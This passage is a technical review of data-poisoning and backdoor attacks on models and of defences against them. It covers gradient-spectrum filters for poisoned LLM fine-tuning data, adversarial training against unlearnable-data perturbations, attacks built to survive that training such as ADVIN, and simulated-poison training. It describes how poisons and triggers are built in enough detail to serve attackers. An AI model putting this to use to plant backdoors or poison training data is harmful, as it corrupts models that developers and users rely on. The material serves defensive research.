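*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and got similar results at 10% poisoning. GraCeFul performed badly when most examples were poisoned, as expected of a filter that discards the smaller cluster. GradSentry's own filter splits each gradient matrix into independent directions, without clustering, and measures how evenly the gradient is spread over the 16 strongest. This measure, called spectral entropy, is 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equal. The filter discards examples with high values. It found every poison at poisoning rates from 1% to 90% and took 20 to 50 milliseconds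 per example, so a million examples would take 6 to 14 hours. On WebQA, however, around 44% of the examples it discarded were clean.

#### Detecting the trigger or a long answer

The main experiments in both papers use the same malicious output, the correct answer followed by a sentence telling the reader to click a link, which may make the poisons unusually easy to find. Each token that counts towards the loss adds at most one direction to the output layer's gradient. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, an answer of $m$ tokens has a spectral entropy of at most $\ln m/\ln 16$. An answer therefore needs at least seven tokens to exceed 0.7, GradSentry's default threshold when the data have no clear gap. The clean answers average about five tokens and the malicious sentence adds roughly a dozen, so GradSentry may be detecting long answers more than backdoors.

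GraCeFul could benefit in a different way, because the same sentence produces similar gradients in every poisoned example. An untuned model would also assign the link a high loss. Neither paper includes a simple loss filter among its baselines, so the experiments don't show that gradients are needed here.

Wu and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to control the gradients. Zhao and colleagues designed such an attack against GradSentry, called gradient dilution, and discuss a possible stronger version. A simpler test would use a trigger that makes the model replace the correct answer with a short wrong one, such as "Lyon" instead of "Paris". If that answer and the end marker take three tokens, the spectral entropy cannot exceed 0.40.

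## Ordinary adversarial training on poisoned data

A filter that ranks examples by loss or gradient needs some clean ones to keep, and there are none if an attacker has altered every image in the dataset. Adversarial training keeps all the images and teaches the model to give the right answer throughout a small neighbourhood of each one. If the attacker made only small changes, that neighbourhood also contains the clean original.

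### The objective and how to minimise it

Let $\hat{x}_i$ be a training image as the defender receives it, possibly already altered. Let $\varepsilon_d$, the defender's radius, be the largest change the defender makes to an image during training. Adversarial training chooses $\theta$ to minimise the mean, over all images, of the inner maximum $\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon_d} \ell(f_\theta(\hat{x}_i + \delta_i), y_i)$.

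Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Each batch goes through these steps:

1. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel.
2. Move the pixels a short step in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change exceeds the radius, shrink it back.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 several times.
4. Update the model's parameters to lower the loss on the changed images.

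Adversarial training computes new perturbations for every batch because the model keeps changing. A model trained on a fixed set of perturbed images only has to fit those exact images, so poisoned images can mislead it even though adversarial training uses similar images.

The radius can limit either the change to each pixel or the Euclidean length of the change to the whole image. The budgets below are per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, unless the text gives a Euclidean length.

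### Attacks that alter every image

Two kinds of small perturbation can make a whole dataset almost useless for ordinary training. Both leave the labels correct.

Error-minimising noise makes the images too easy to fit. Huang and colleagues introduced it in 2021. They alternate between adjusting the noise and training a network, and both steps aim to lower the training loss. The finished noise brings the loss close to zero, which leaves little training signal for a new network to learn anything else about the images.

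The other kind carries features of the wrong class. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) train a network on clean data and then perturb each image until that network misclassifies it. A photograph of a dog might gain faint patterns that the network associates with cats but keep the label "dog". A new network trained on such photographs learns that the cat patterns mean "dog", so it classifies clean photographs of cats as dogs.

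With a budget of 8, this attack reduced the test accuracy of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Error-minimising noise reduced it to 19.85%, while random noise of the same size reduced it only to 90.52%. On ImageNet, a version of the attack that pushes every image of a class towards the same wrong class reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%.

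Fowl and colleagues tested their explanation by giving each poisoned image the label of the class whose features it carried. Accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, so the images still contained useful information but had the wrong labels. A defender can't relabel the images this way, because finding the new labels requires the network that the attacker trained on clean data.

A loss filter would not help either. The victim's network classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly, but only 6.16% of their clean originals.

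These attacks work only if almost the whole dataset is poisoned. When Fowl and colleagues left 20% of CIFAR-10 clean, a network trained on everything reached 88.23% accuracy, compared with 87.90% for one trained on the clean fifth alone. The poisoned images were nearly worthless as training data, but they did no further damage. The attacks therefore suit someone who wants to protect their own photographs better than someone who can contribute a few files to a large web dataset. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats such perturbations mainly as a way for owners to stop others from training on their data.

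### A bound on the loss for the clean originals

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove that adversarial training on the poisoned images limits the loss on the clean ones. Suppose the attacker changes each original $x_i$ into $\hat{x}_i$ by at most $\varepsilon_a$, and leaves its label alone. The change that would undo the attack is $x_i - \hat{x}_i$, which has the same size as the attacker's change. If $\varepsilon_d \ge \varepsilon_a$, the defender's inner maximum includes this change among its options, so

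$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon_d} \ell\big(f_\theta(\hat{x}_i+\delta),\, y_i\big).$$

Averaging over all examples gives

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) \;\le\; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta;\, \text{poisoned data}) \qquad \text{for every } \theta.$$

The right-hand side is the quantity that adversarial training minimises. The defender doesn't need to know what the attacker did to any image.

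For example, if the attacker changes a pixel from 100 to 108, a defender with a radius of 8 trains on values from 100 to 116, which include the original. If the attacker changes the pixel to 132, the defender trains on values from 124 to 140, which exclude the original, so the bound no longer applies. A radius of 32 would restore the bound, but the model would have to give the same answer for every value from 100 to 164.

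Tao and colleagues state the theorem for distributions, using a Wasserstein distance. This distance is the farthest any example has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and changing a label counts as moving an infinite distance. Adversarial training is then a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) with an ambiguity set centred on the poisoned data.

The bound is useful only if the worst-case loss is low. It also holds for the error rate, so accuracy on the originals must be at least as high as worst-case accuracy on the poisoned images. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) reports that an adversarially trained network withstood PGD on only about 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images, even without poisoning. The bound could therefore guarantee an accuracy of at most about 70%, whereas the network's accuracy on clean test images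 was 85%. The guarantee may be lower still, because PGD can miss the worst perturbation.

The theorem also covers only the unpoisoned originals of the training images, so good test accuracy still depends on generalisation. Because the theorem limits only an average, an attacker can change the prediction for one chosen image without exceeding that limit. Geiping and colleagues have adapted adversarial training to such targeted attacks by simulating the poisons.

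#### A numerical example with weak features

Tao and colleagues explain the effect with a two-class example. One strong feature averages $+1$ in the first class and $-1$ in the second, while many weak features average $+0.01$ and $-0.01$. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1.

With 30,000 weak features, the best classifier combines them all and is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.02 can reverse the sign of every weak feature's average. Ordinary training on the altered data then gives the weak features weights with the wrong sign, and accuracy on clean data falls to 15.9%.

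Adversarial training with a radius of 0.02 makes the model rely on the strong feature rather than the weak ones, because a change of that size can reverse the weak features. The model's accuracy is 84.1%. It loses 13.6 percentage points by not using the weak features, which were useful in the clean data.

### How much accuracy comes back

Tao and colleagues ran six attacks on CIFAR-10 with the attacker's budget and the defender's radius both set to 8. The table shows the percentage of clean test images that an 18-layer network classified correctly.

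| Perturbation in the training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62 | 85.18 |
| Noise from a network trained to generate it | 15.76 | 82.84 |
| Wrong-class features, different for each image | 15.70 | 84.18 |
| Extra right-class features, different for each image | 61.35 | 86.74 |
| Wrong-class features, one pattern per class | 9.40 | 86.37 |
| Extra right-class features, one pattern per class | 13.58 | 83.18 |
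| Random noise, one pattern per class | 10.12 | 84.57 |

In every case, adversarial training brought accuracy to within about two and a half points of its level on unpoisoned data, and sometimes above it. The last attack needs no trained network and takes about six seconds to prepare, yet it reduced the accuracy of ordinary training to roughly chance level.

The defender has to search for the worst perturbation. Training with random noise of the same size instead left accuracy between 10% and 28% for five of the six attacks. In tests by Fowl and colleagues, adversarial training reached 83.01% accuracy against the version of their attack that pushes each class towards one wrong class, while the next-best defence, differentially private training, reached 24.61%.

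A radius smaller than the attacker's can also work. In a separate experiment, Tao and colleagues gave the attacker a Euclidean budget of 0.5. The defender's best radius was about 0.4 against patterns shared by a whole class and 0.25 against perturbations computed for each image. A radius of 0.1 was enough to neutralise most of the random patterns. The condition $\varepsilon_d \ge \varepsilon_a$ is sufficient for protection but not always necessary, which helps a defender who has to guess the attacker's budget.

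#### What the defence costs

Adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10 lowers accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, even though there is no poison to defend against. The loss is larger on harder datasets. Fowl and colleagues cite a fall from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet, though they took these figures from a public code repository rather than measuring them. The figures are for unpoisoned data, and Fowl and colleagues expect a further drop with poisons. Training also takes more computation, since ten PGD steps require ten extra gradient calculations for every update. Tao and colleagues warn that adversarial training may also widen the gap in accuracy between groups.

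A defender with some trusted data can train on that data alone, which takes less computation. In experiments by Fowl and colleagues, ordinary training on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images gave 82.30% accuracy, about the same as adversarial training on 50,000 poisoned ones. Adversarial training is most useful when the defender can't tell which images are clean, or when none are.

### Attacks designed to survive adversarial training

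Later attackers looked for perturbations that adversarial training can't neutralise. They can't violate the inequality when the theorem's conditions hold, because it applies to every model and every perturbation in the budget. But they can exceed the defender's radius, make the worst-case loss hard to reduce, or attack something the theorem doesn't cover.

#### Inducing noise

Wang and colleagues first examined why earlier perturbations fail. Attackers had computed them with ordinarily trained networks, which rely on weak features that adversarial training ignores. With error-minimising noise, the defender's inner maximisation also raises the loss again, so the network has something to learn.

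Their own perturbation, adversarially inducing noise (ADVIN), uses features that an adversarially trained network relies on. It also pushes all the images of one class towards the same other class. This consistency is important, because choosing the target separately for each image left adversarial training effective. The attacker repeats two steps:

1. Alter the images so that a source network assigns each one to the next class in a fixed cycle.
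2. Train the source network adversarially to predict those wrong classes on the altered images.

The attacker stops perturbing the images when the source network assigns the intended wrong class to 99% of them, then publishes the images with their original labels. The perturbation budget in these experiments was 32, four times the usual radius. The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

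| Defender's radius | Unpoisoned data | Data with ADVIN |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.62 | 18.05 |
| 4 | 90.17 | 22.16 |
| 8 | 85.14 | 56.52 |
| 16 | 67.94 | 67.36 |
| 32 | 34.50 | 32.53 |

ADVIN is consistent with the bound. At a radius of 8, a clean original can be 24 units outside the region the defender covers, so the theorem doesn't apply. At 32 it does apply, and the attack lowers accuracy by only two points, but the model is useless even on unpoisoned data. The defender's best choice in this table is 16, where accuracy is 18 points lower than at a radius of 8 with no attack.

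ADVIN damaged robustness, which adversarial training is meant to improve, even more. At a radius of 8, accuracy on test images adversarially perturbed by up to 8 fell from 51.71% to 0.57%.

The attack also has weaknesses. A change of 32 is an eighth of the full pixel range and easier to notice than a change of 8, although Wang and colleagues consider the images' content unaffected. The network's worst-case accuracy on the poisoned training images also exceeded 95%, compared with the usual 70%, which might make a careful defender suspicious. Like the earlier attacks, ADVIN needs to poison almost the whole dataset. With 80% of the images poisoned, clean accuracy was still 80.57%.

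#### Reinforcing weak features

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, set both the attacker's budget and the defender's radius to 8. Their "hypocritical" perturbations make each image look more like its own class to a slightly robust network, so the victim model relies on weak features it would otherwise ignore.

In the example with 30,000 weak features, the attacker raises the average of each weak feature from 0.01 to 0.03. A defender with a radius of 0.02 can reduce it only to 0.01, so the trained model keeps using the weak features. Its accuracy on clean data is 97.7%, higher than the 84.1% of a model that uses only the strong feature. But if the test inputs are perturbed by 0.02, its accuracy drops to 15.6%, while the model that uses only the strong feature would have 83.6% accuracy.

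The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy after adversarial training rose from 82.17% to 88.07%, but accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong test-time attacks, fell from 46.99% to 35.44%.

The 2021 bound still holds here, because it covers only the loss on clean images, which improved. It does not cover images perturbed at test time. A second theorem in the 2022 paper covers them if the defender doubles the radius. The poisoned image is within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and a test-time attacker can move the original by up to another $\varepsilon$, so the perturbed image is always within $2\varepsilon$ of the poisoned one. In practice, a radius of 14 was enough to restore accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.63%, with a clean accuracy of 80.00%.

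#### Entangled features

A 2023 attack, covered in a survey by Li and colleagues, challenges the view that adversarial training reliably protects clean accuracy. Its perturbations entangle the classes, giving images with different labels similar internal features. One variant pushes each image away from others in its class, and the other variant pulls it towards a different class.

If the defender's radius covers the attacker's budget, this approach can only make the bound loose. Suppose a cat is at 0 and a dog at 30 on a single scale, and the defender's radius and the attacker's budget are both 8. Without poisoning, the defender trains on the ranges $-8$ to 8 for the cat and 22 to 38 for the dog, and a model can classify both ranges correctly. An attacker who moves the animals to 8 and 22 changes the ranges to 0 to 16 and 14 to 30, which overlap, so every model has a high worst-case loss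 for at least one animal. The bound still holds, but it no longer guarantees that the model classifies both originals correctly, although the model might still do so, for instance with a boundary at 15.

Adversarial training remains effective against most availability perturbations. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) find that it still works against the neural tangent generalization attack, which dates from 2021, and against similar clean-label attacks. They also find that simple image transformations weaken the 2021 attack, and that a linear classifier can separate the perturbed images by class, which makes the tampering easier to detect.

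### Whether patch backdoors become easier to plant

The theorem gives no guarantee against an ordinary backdoor, because the attacker has changed the label and a patch changes a few pixels by far more than 8. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 3-by-3-pixel square that changes all three colour values by half their range has a Euclidean length of 2.6, which is five times the budget of 0.5 in the experiment above.

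Adversarial training may even help the attacker. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites several papers, beginning with Weng and colleagues in 2020, which generally found that models trained to resist some adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. A plausible reason is that a backdoor trigger such as a bright patch is a strong feature. The defender's small perturbations make weak features unreliable but can't erase the patch, so the model may rely more on the patch.

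Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that how well adversarial training protects against backdoors depends on the types of perturbation used in training. They found that spatial adversarial examples, which shift or distort parts of an image instead of changing pixel values slightly, gave notable protection against common patch backdoors. Combining perturbation types gave satisfactory results across different backdoors.

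An experiment by Tao and colleagues supports this argument, although it involves no backdoor. Each image has an easy handwritten digit above a harder CIFAR-10 photograph, and either half reveals the class. Ordinary networks use only the digit. Earlier researchers had found that adversarial training with changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made no difference. With randomised digits, accuracy was 51.6%, about the same as guessing. Tao and colleagues allowed unlimited changes to the digit and none to the photograph, and accuracy rose to 91.2%. However, they knew which half to distrust, whereas a defender rarely knows where a trigger is.

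Evidence from backdoors that nobody planted is mixed. The 2022 paper *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* searched adversarially trained ImageNet networks for patterns that act like triggers. It concludes that adversarial training helps to some extent but considerably reduces accuracy. One search still found a pattern that worked 60% of the time in a network trained with a fairly large Euclidean radius of 3.

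### Why lower sensitivity weakens backdoors and useful learning together

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses what happens when training makes a model less sensitive to its inputs. For a small Euclidean radius $\varepsilon$,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta) \;\approx\; \ell(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_2.$$

Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like a penalty on the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels. Granziol studies a closely related penalty, which has strength $\kappa$ and applies to the square of that length.

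The mathematical model is kernel ridge regression, which is equivalent to certain very wide neural networks. It predicts the output for a new input from the training examples most similar to it. Suppose $n$ is the number of training examples and $m$ of them are nearly identical poisons with the attacker's label $y_t$. They shift the prediction for an input with the trigger by

$$\Delta f = k_0\, y_t\, \frac{m}{n\lambda + k_\zeta\, m}.$$

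Here $k_0$ is the similarity between that input and the poisons, $k_\zeta$ is a poison's similarity to itself, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the ordinary penalty on complex models. The shift grows in proportion to $m$ when there are few poisons and levels off at $k_0y_t/k_\zeta$ when there are many.

The gradient penalty works like a filter on the patterns that the model can learn. A pattern of frequency $\omega$, meaning how rapidly it varies across the input space, keeps the share

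$$s(\omega) = \frac{a(\omega)}{a(\omega) + \lambda + \kappa\,\omega^2},$$

where $a(\omega)$ is the strength of that frequency in the kernel. Take $a=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$. Without the gradient penalty, the model keeps 91% of every pattern. With $\kappa=1$, it keeps 84% of a slow pattern with $\omega=0.3$ but only 10% of a fast one with $\omega=3$.

A backdoor with a small trigger works only if the model's output can change sharply in response to a small change in the input. The model also needs this sensitivity to tell similar classes apart, and the penalty restricts it in both cases. Granziol's theorem expresses the resulting loss of capacity as a fall in the model's effective degrees of freedom, the amount of independent detail it can fit.

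A backdoor can be effective yet hard to detect from input gradients when the triggered input is close to the poisons relative to the kernel's length scale. The penalty increases the length scale, which should make this condition easier to meet, so Granziol's claim that the penalty makes it harder looks mistaken.

The experiments confirm the trade-off for a 110-layer network on CIFAR images. The attacker marked 2% of the images with an L shape and gave them wrong labels.

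| Penalty $\kappa$ | Clean accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Clean accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85 | 82.10 | 84.19 | 88.18 |
| 30,000 | 79.18 | 71.96 | 82.28 | 81.99 |
| 100,000 | 75.17 | 6.63 | 79.05 | 70.68 |

The strongest penalty nearly stopped the backdoor after 90 epochs, but accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with the weakest penalty. Training five times as long recovered 3.9 of those points but also restored most of the backdoor's effect.

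Granziol suggests that longer training improves the trade-off itself, but the table only partly supports this. Longer training with a stronger penalty gave 1.4 points more accuracy at an attack success rate of about 82%, but no gain at about 71%.

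## Adversarial poisoning training, which simulates the attack in every batch

Ordinary adversarial training alters an image to raise the loss on that same image. A targeted poisoning attack alters some images to change the prediction for a different one. For example, an attacker might alter photographs of Labradors so that the model misclassifies an otter. To prepare a model for this, a defender has to alter some images while checking the predictions for others. Geiping and colleagues introduced a way to do this in 2021, which they call adversarial poisoning training or poison immunity. It creates new poisons in every batch and trains the model to resist them.

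### From the attacker's problem to the defender's

The attacker chooses changes $\Delta_a$ to the training images so that the model trained on them, with parameters $\theta(\Delta_a)$, has a low loss when the target $x^t$ carries the wrong label $y^{\text{adv}}$. Suppose that the defender may also change the training images, by $\Delta_d$, and wants this loss to be as high as possible. The two of them play a game:

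$$\min_{\Delta_a}\,\max_{\Delta_d}\; \ell\big(f_{\theta(\Delta_a+\Delta_d)}(x^t),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big).$$

Both changes are added to the same images, so the trained model depends only on their sum. Any algorithm that finds good changes for the attacker can therefore also help the defender, who can use an existing attack instead of inventing a new procedure.

In practice the defender doesn't know the attacker's changes, the target or the intended label, and can't wait for the attack before responding. Geiping and colleagues therefore use ordinary training images as surrogate targets. The defender knows their labels and can check whether a simulated attack would change the model's predictions. If the real target resembles the training data, a model that resists attacks on thousands of random surrogates should usually resist an attack on the real target.

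A workshop version of the paper by Geiping and colleagues states the resulting objective more directly, as a choice of model parameters. Write $(x,y)$ for an image that the defender will poison and $(u,v)$ for a surrogate target with its correct label. Training solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_x),\,y\big)+\ell\big(f_\theta(u+\delta_u),\,v\big)\Big],$$

where $\delta_x$ and $\delta_u$ are the changes, within the perturbation budget, that best serve the simulated attacker. For a targeted attack $\delta_u$ is zero, because the attacker leaves the target unmodified. For a backdoor it is the trigger. If the simulated attacker only wants to raise the loss on both images, the objective becomes ordinary adversarial training.

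In the game, the defender raises the loss on the wrong label, whereas this objective lowers the loss on the correct one. Geiping and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, which is exactly true for two classes. With more classes, lowering the loss on the correct label is a stricter requirement, because the model must also avoid every other wrong label.

### One training batch, step by step

The procedure for defending against gradient matching, in which the poisons' gradient imitates that of a mislabelled target, looks like this:

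1. Draw a batch of training images. The experiments use 128.
2. Put each image in the poison group with probability $s$, and otherwise in the target group. With $s=0.75$, about 96 images become poisons and 32 become targets.
3. Choose the most common label in the poison group as the malicious label for the targets.
4. Alter the images in the poison group for five steps, so that training on them would push the model towards giving the targets the malicious label.
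5. Put the two groups back together, each image with its original label.
6. Update the model on the combined batch.

The malicious label is used only in step 4. When the model trains in step 6, an otter in the target group still has its correct label. The altered Labradors push the model towards classifying the otter as a Labrador, while the otter's own loss favours the correct class in the same update. The model can lower both only by relying on features for which the two losses don't conflict.

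Step 3 uses a single malicious label because the simulated attacker aims at many targets at once. If each target had its own random label, their gradients would largely cancel in the average, leaving little for the poisons' gradients to match. Real gradient-matching poisons also come from the class that the attacker wants the target to join, so using the most common label gives the simulation as many such poisons as possible. With ten equally common classes, about 14 of the 96 images usually share that label.

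Five steps are few compared with the 250 in the original attack, but the real attacker has a harder job. Real poisons must still work after a complete training run on a network whose starting parameters the attacker doesn't know. The defender knows the current model's parameters exactly, and the simulated poisons only have to work for one update. Geiping and colleagues chose five steps as a compromise between a strong simulated attack and a tolerable running time.

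Generating new poisons in every batch also matters, because a model trained on a fixed set can learn to cope with that set without becoming resistant to the poisons that would work against its later parameters. Geiping and colleagues contrast their method with one by Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr, who generate poisons in advance for a fixed network and then train on them.

### Mixup and cutout as simulated attacks

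If the simulated attack is simple enough, the procedure turns into data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly changing training images so that a model generalises better. Consider an attacker who superimposes a faint copy of the target on each poison. With opacity $\varepsilon$, the simulated poison is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,x+\varepsilon\,u.$$

Mixup, a common augmentation, blends pairs of training images in this way. Standard mixup also blends their labels, whereas the procedure above keeps the poison's label. Cutout covers a random rectangle of the image with grey, which amounts to simulating a patch attack with a plain grey patch. CutMix fills the rectangle with part of another training image instead.

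Borgnia and colleagues had proposed such augmentations as defences against poisoning in 2020, and this derivation offers a reason why they help. It also suggests a limit, since mixup and cutout simulate an attacker who does no optimisation, so they train a model only against crude poisons.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Geiping and colleagues tested the defence mainly on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, trained for 40 epochs. They set $s$ to 0.75 for all targeted attacks. The attacker could usually alter 1% of the images (500) by up to 16 per pixel.

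The attacks differ in how they influence the victim's network. MetaPoison simulates a few steps of the victim's training to predict the poisons' effect. Poison Frogs gives the poisons nearly the same internal features as the target, and Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target with poisons in feature space. The hidden-trigger backdoor alters training images so that their features match those of images with a patch, but the patch appears only at test time.

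The victim may train a network from scratch, fine-tune every layer of an existing one, or retrain only its last layer (labelled "transfer" in the table). The figures are attack success rates in per cent. The models in the last column were all trained against simulated gradient matching, whichever attack was later used on them.

| Attack | Victim's training | No defence | Same attack simulated | Gradient matching simulated |
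|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaPoison | From scratch | 69.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning | 80 | 0 | 8.33 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Poison Frogs | Transfer | 100 | 15 | 0 |
| Gradient matching, squared-error version | Transfer | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Transfer | 55.59 | 24.78 | 3.32 |

Clean accuracy fell from 92.01% to 88.32% in the gradient-matching test and from 86.11% to 81.34% in the MetaPoison test.

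Most of these rates come from only 20 attempts, each with a random target and a separately trained network. Zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate up to about 14%, because at that rate all 20 attempts would fail about 5% of the time ($0.86^{20}\approx 0.05$). The MetaPoison test used ten ready-made poisoned datasets, and one success in ten is compatible with a rate as high as 39%. The fall from 90% to 0% is still far too large to be chance.

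Small samples also limit what we can conclude from the last column. Training against gradient matching seems to protect against other attacks, which fits an earlier finding that training on the strongest test-time attack also protects against weaker ones. It even looks more effective against Poison Frogs than training against Poison Frogs itself, but the difference is between zero and three successful attacks in 20. The evidence is stronger for the hidden-trigger backdoor, where each trial measures success on 1,000 test images and the difference is about three standard errors.

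Of the targeted attacks, the defence was weakest against Convex Polytope, a predecessor of Bullseye Polytope. The attack succeeded 90% of the time without the defence and 40% with it, a result that appears only in the appendix. Geiping and colleagues ran the attack in a special setting where it works well, using features from a network trained on CIFAR-100. The reported errors imply about ten attempts.

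#### Other defences in the transfer test

The next table compares defences against Bullseye Polytope when the victim retrains only the last layer.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% | 8 min |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.34% | 7 min |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.09% | 9 min |
| Adversarial training, $\varepsilon=8$ | 5% | 77.80% | 42 min |
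| Adversarial training, $\varepsilon=16$ | 5% | 58.98% | 43 min |
| Adversarial poisoning, $s=0.25$ | 90% | 91.24% | 31 min |
| Adversarial poisoning, $s=0.5$ | 70% | 89.83% | 35 min |
| Adversarial poisoning, $s=0.75$ | 10% | 88.64% | 40 min |

At $s=0.75$, adversarial poisoning training blocked the attack about as often as ordinary adversarial training did, since the difference between 5% and 10% is one attempt in 20. It kept almost 11 points more accuracy than ordinary adversarial training with a radius of 8, and took about the same time. Lower values of $s$ gave little protection here. A larger poison group gives the simulated attacker more images for each target, which probably makes the simulation more realistic.

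The two filters, activation clustering and spectral signatures, did better still. Both look for unusual groups in the network's internal features, and they stopped every attempt with almost no loss of accuracy in about a quarter of the time. Geiping and colleagues say their own method matches the filters, which overstates its performance, but they are right that this test favours filtering. Bullseye Polytope gathers hundreds of poisons around one target, where they form a conspicuous cluster, and the defender gave the spectral filter the exact number of poisons.

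#### What changes inside the model

Geiping and colleagues plotted the internal features of images under attack. In an undefended network, Bullseye Polytope poisons clustered around the target and were still classified under their training label, so the network gave the target that label too. In the defended network, the poisons no longer clustered around the target, and those that came close to it received the target's label instead of their training label, as if they were mislabelled images of the target's class.

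Much of this protection lies in the features. In one test, a publisher trained a network with the defence, and a user then retrained the last layer on poisoned data without any defence. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 10% when the user also applied the defence and 100% when nobody did. A publisher could therefore do most of the defensive training once for many users, although this test used CIFAR-10 for both stages.

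### An attacker who trains with the same defence

Geiping and colleagues found their method extremely effective against attackers who don't expect it, but they give this result little weight. Gradient-matching poisons depend on how the victim trains, so almost any change to the training procedure, including a new learning rate, weakens them. The attacks in the table above are therefore adaptive where possible.

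The adaptive attacker trains a surrogate network with the same defence and settings as the victim. For gradient matching, the attacker then computes the target's gradient on this surrogate, which should resemble the victim's network more closely than one trained without the defence would. The attacker doesn't know the random starting parameters or the order of the batches when the victim trains from scratch, but has an exact copy of the starting network when the victim uses an existing one. MetaPoison's 10% success rate is for an attacker who didn't plan for the defence, because its ready-made datasets predate it.

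The researchers also let the attacker simulate the defender's poisons while optimising the real ones. This weakened the attack because the random changes hid the direction in which the attacker should alter the pixels, a problem called gradient masking. A similar approach did work against ordinary adversarial training when the defender's radius was smaller than the attacker's budget.

Gradient masking shows that this search failed, but a better one might succeed. The attacker could average the gradient over many simulated batches before each step to reduce the randomness. The attacks also ran for 240 steps from a single starting point, mainly to save computation. An attacker with enough computing power could also prepare poisons with six defended networks at once, as Geiping and colleagues did with ordinary networks in 2020.

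*Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023) describes a later attack that addresses this mismatch between the attacker's network and the victim's. Retraining on the same poisons can produce many different models. The attacker therefore optimises the poisons for the least favourable parameters in a small neighbourhood, rather than for a single set, so that the poisons still work if the victim's model comes out somewhat differently. This change can be added to many existing attacks, including, in principle, one whose surrogate was trained with the defence.

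The choice of target also matters. Geiping and colleagues drew targets and intended labels at random to estimate an average success rate, and they note that poisoning generally works better between related classes. Training on random surrogates prepares the model for the average case, but a real attacker may need only one of a thousand photographs to be misclassified, and can then pick the photograph and wrong label that look easiest.

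Computing time helps explain why the tests go no further. In each attempt, the attacker and the victim both train a defended network from scratch, which takes about four hours per network on the researchers' graphics processor. Preparing the poisons takes only five minutes. A single figure in the table requires twenty attempts, or about 160 hours.

No theorem limits what an attacker can achieve against the 2021 method, whereas ordinary adversarial training has the bound by Tao and colleagues for attacks that alter a whole dataset. Granziol classes the method among empirical defences that researchers have judged by their test results without analysing how they change a model's sensitivity to its inputs. The feature plots partly explain the method's results but don't establish a bound.

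### Thousands of poisons for one target

Filters work less well when the attacker can alter more than 1% of the data, because they need enough clean examples for the poisons to look unusual. Geiping and colleagues raised the share in steps to 10% of CIFAR-10. At 10%, the attacker has altered all 5,000 images in one class to change the prediction for a single photograph, leaving no clean examples in that class.

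The defence still lowered the success rate, though less than it did at 1%. The researchers describe the success rate as rising roughly logarithmically with the number of poisons, which would mean that each doubling adds about the same amount and an attacker gains less from each extra image. Few attackers could alter an entire class of someone else's dataset, so the test is mainly useful for checking that the defence doesn't fail suddenly.

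### Patch backdoors

Patches are harder to simulate than small changes to every pixel. The attacker can change a few pixels by any amount, and the defender doesn't know where the patch will be or what it will look like.

Geiping and colleagues put a 4-by-4-pixel patch in the lower right corner of 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The patch was either a checkerboard of random noise or a small Firefox logo. The patched images all belong to the class that the attacker wants the patch to trigger.

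The simulation makes patches useless for predicting the label. In the invented batch of cats and dogs, the defender would paste a yellow square on some dogs labelled "dog" and some cats labelled "cat". A model that answers "cat" whenever it finds a yellow square would then be wrong about those dogs. Since the defender can't know that the trigger is a yellow square, the researchers tried four ways of choosing which patches to use in training.

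| Patches used in training | Attack success, noise trigger | Attack success, logo trigger | Clean accuracy, logo test | Training time, logo test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.89% | 79.68% | 91.67% | 17 min |
| Random noise | 29.77% | 66.06% | 91.88% | 20 min |
| Large random noise | 33.87% | 54.45% | 89.02% | 19 min |
| Optimised to be as harmful as possible | 62.70% | 79.86% | 92.01% | 6 h 1 min |
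| Pieces of other training images | 25.80% | 25.62% | 91.15% | 17 min |

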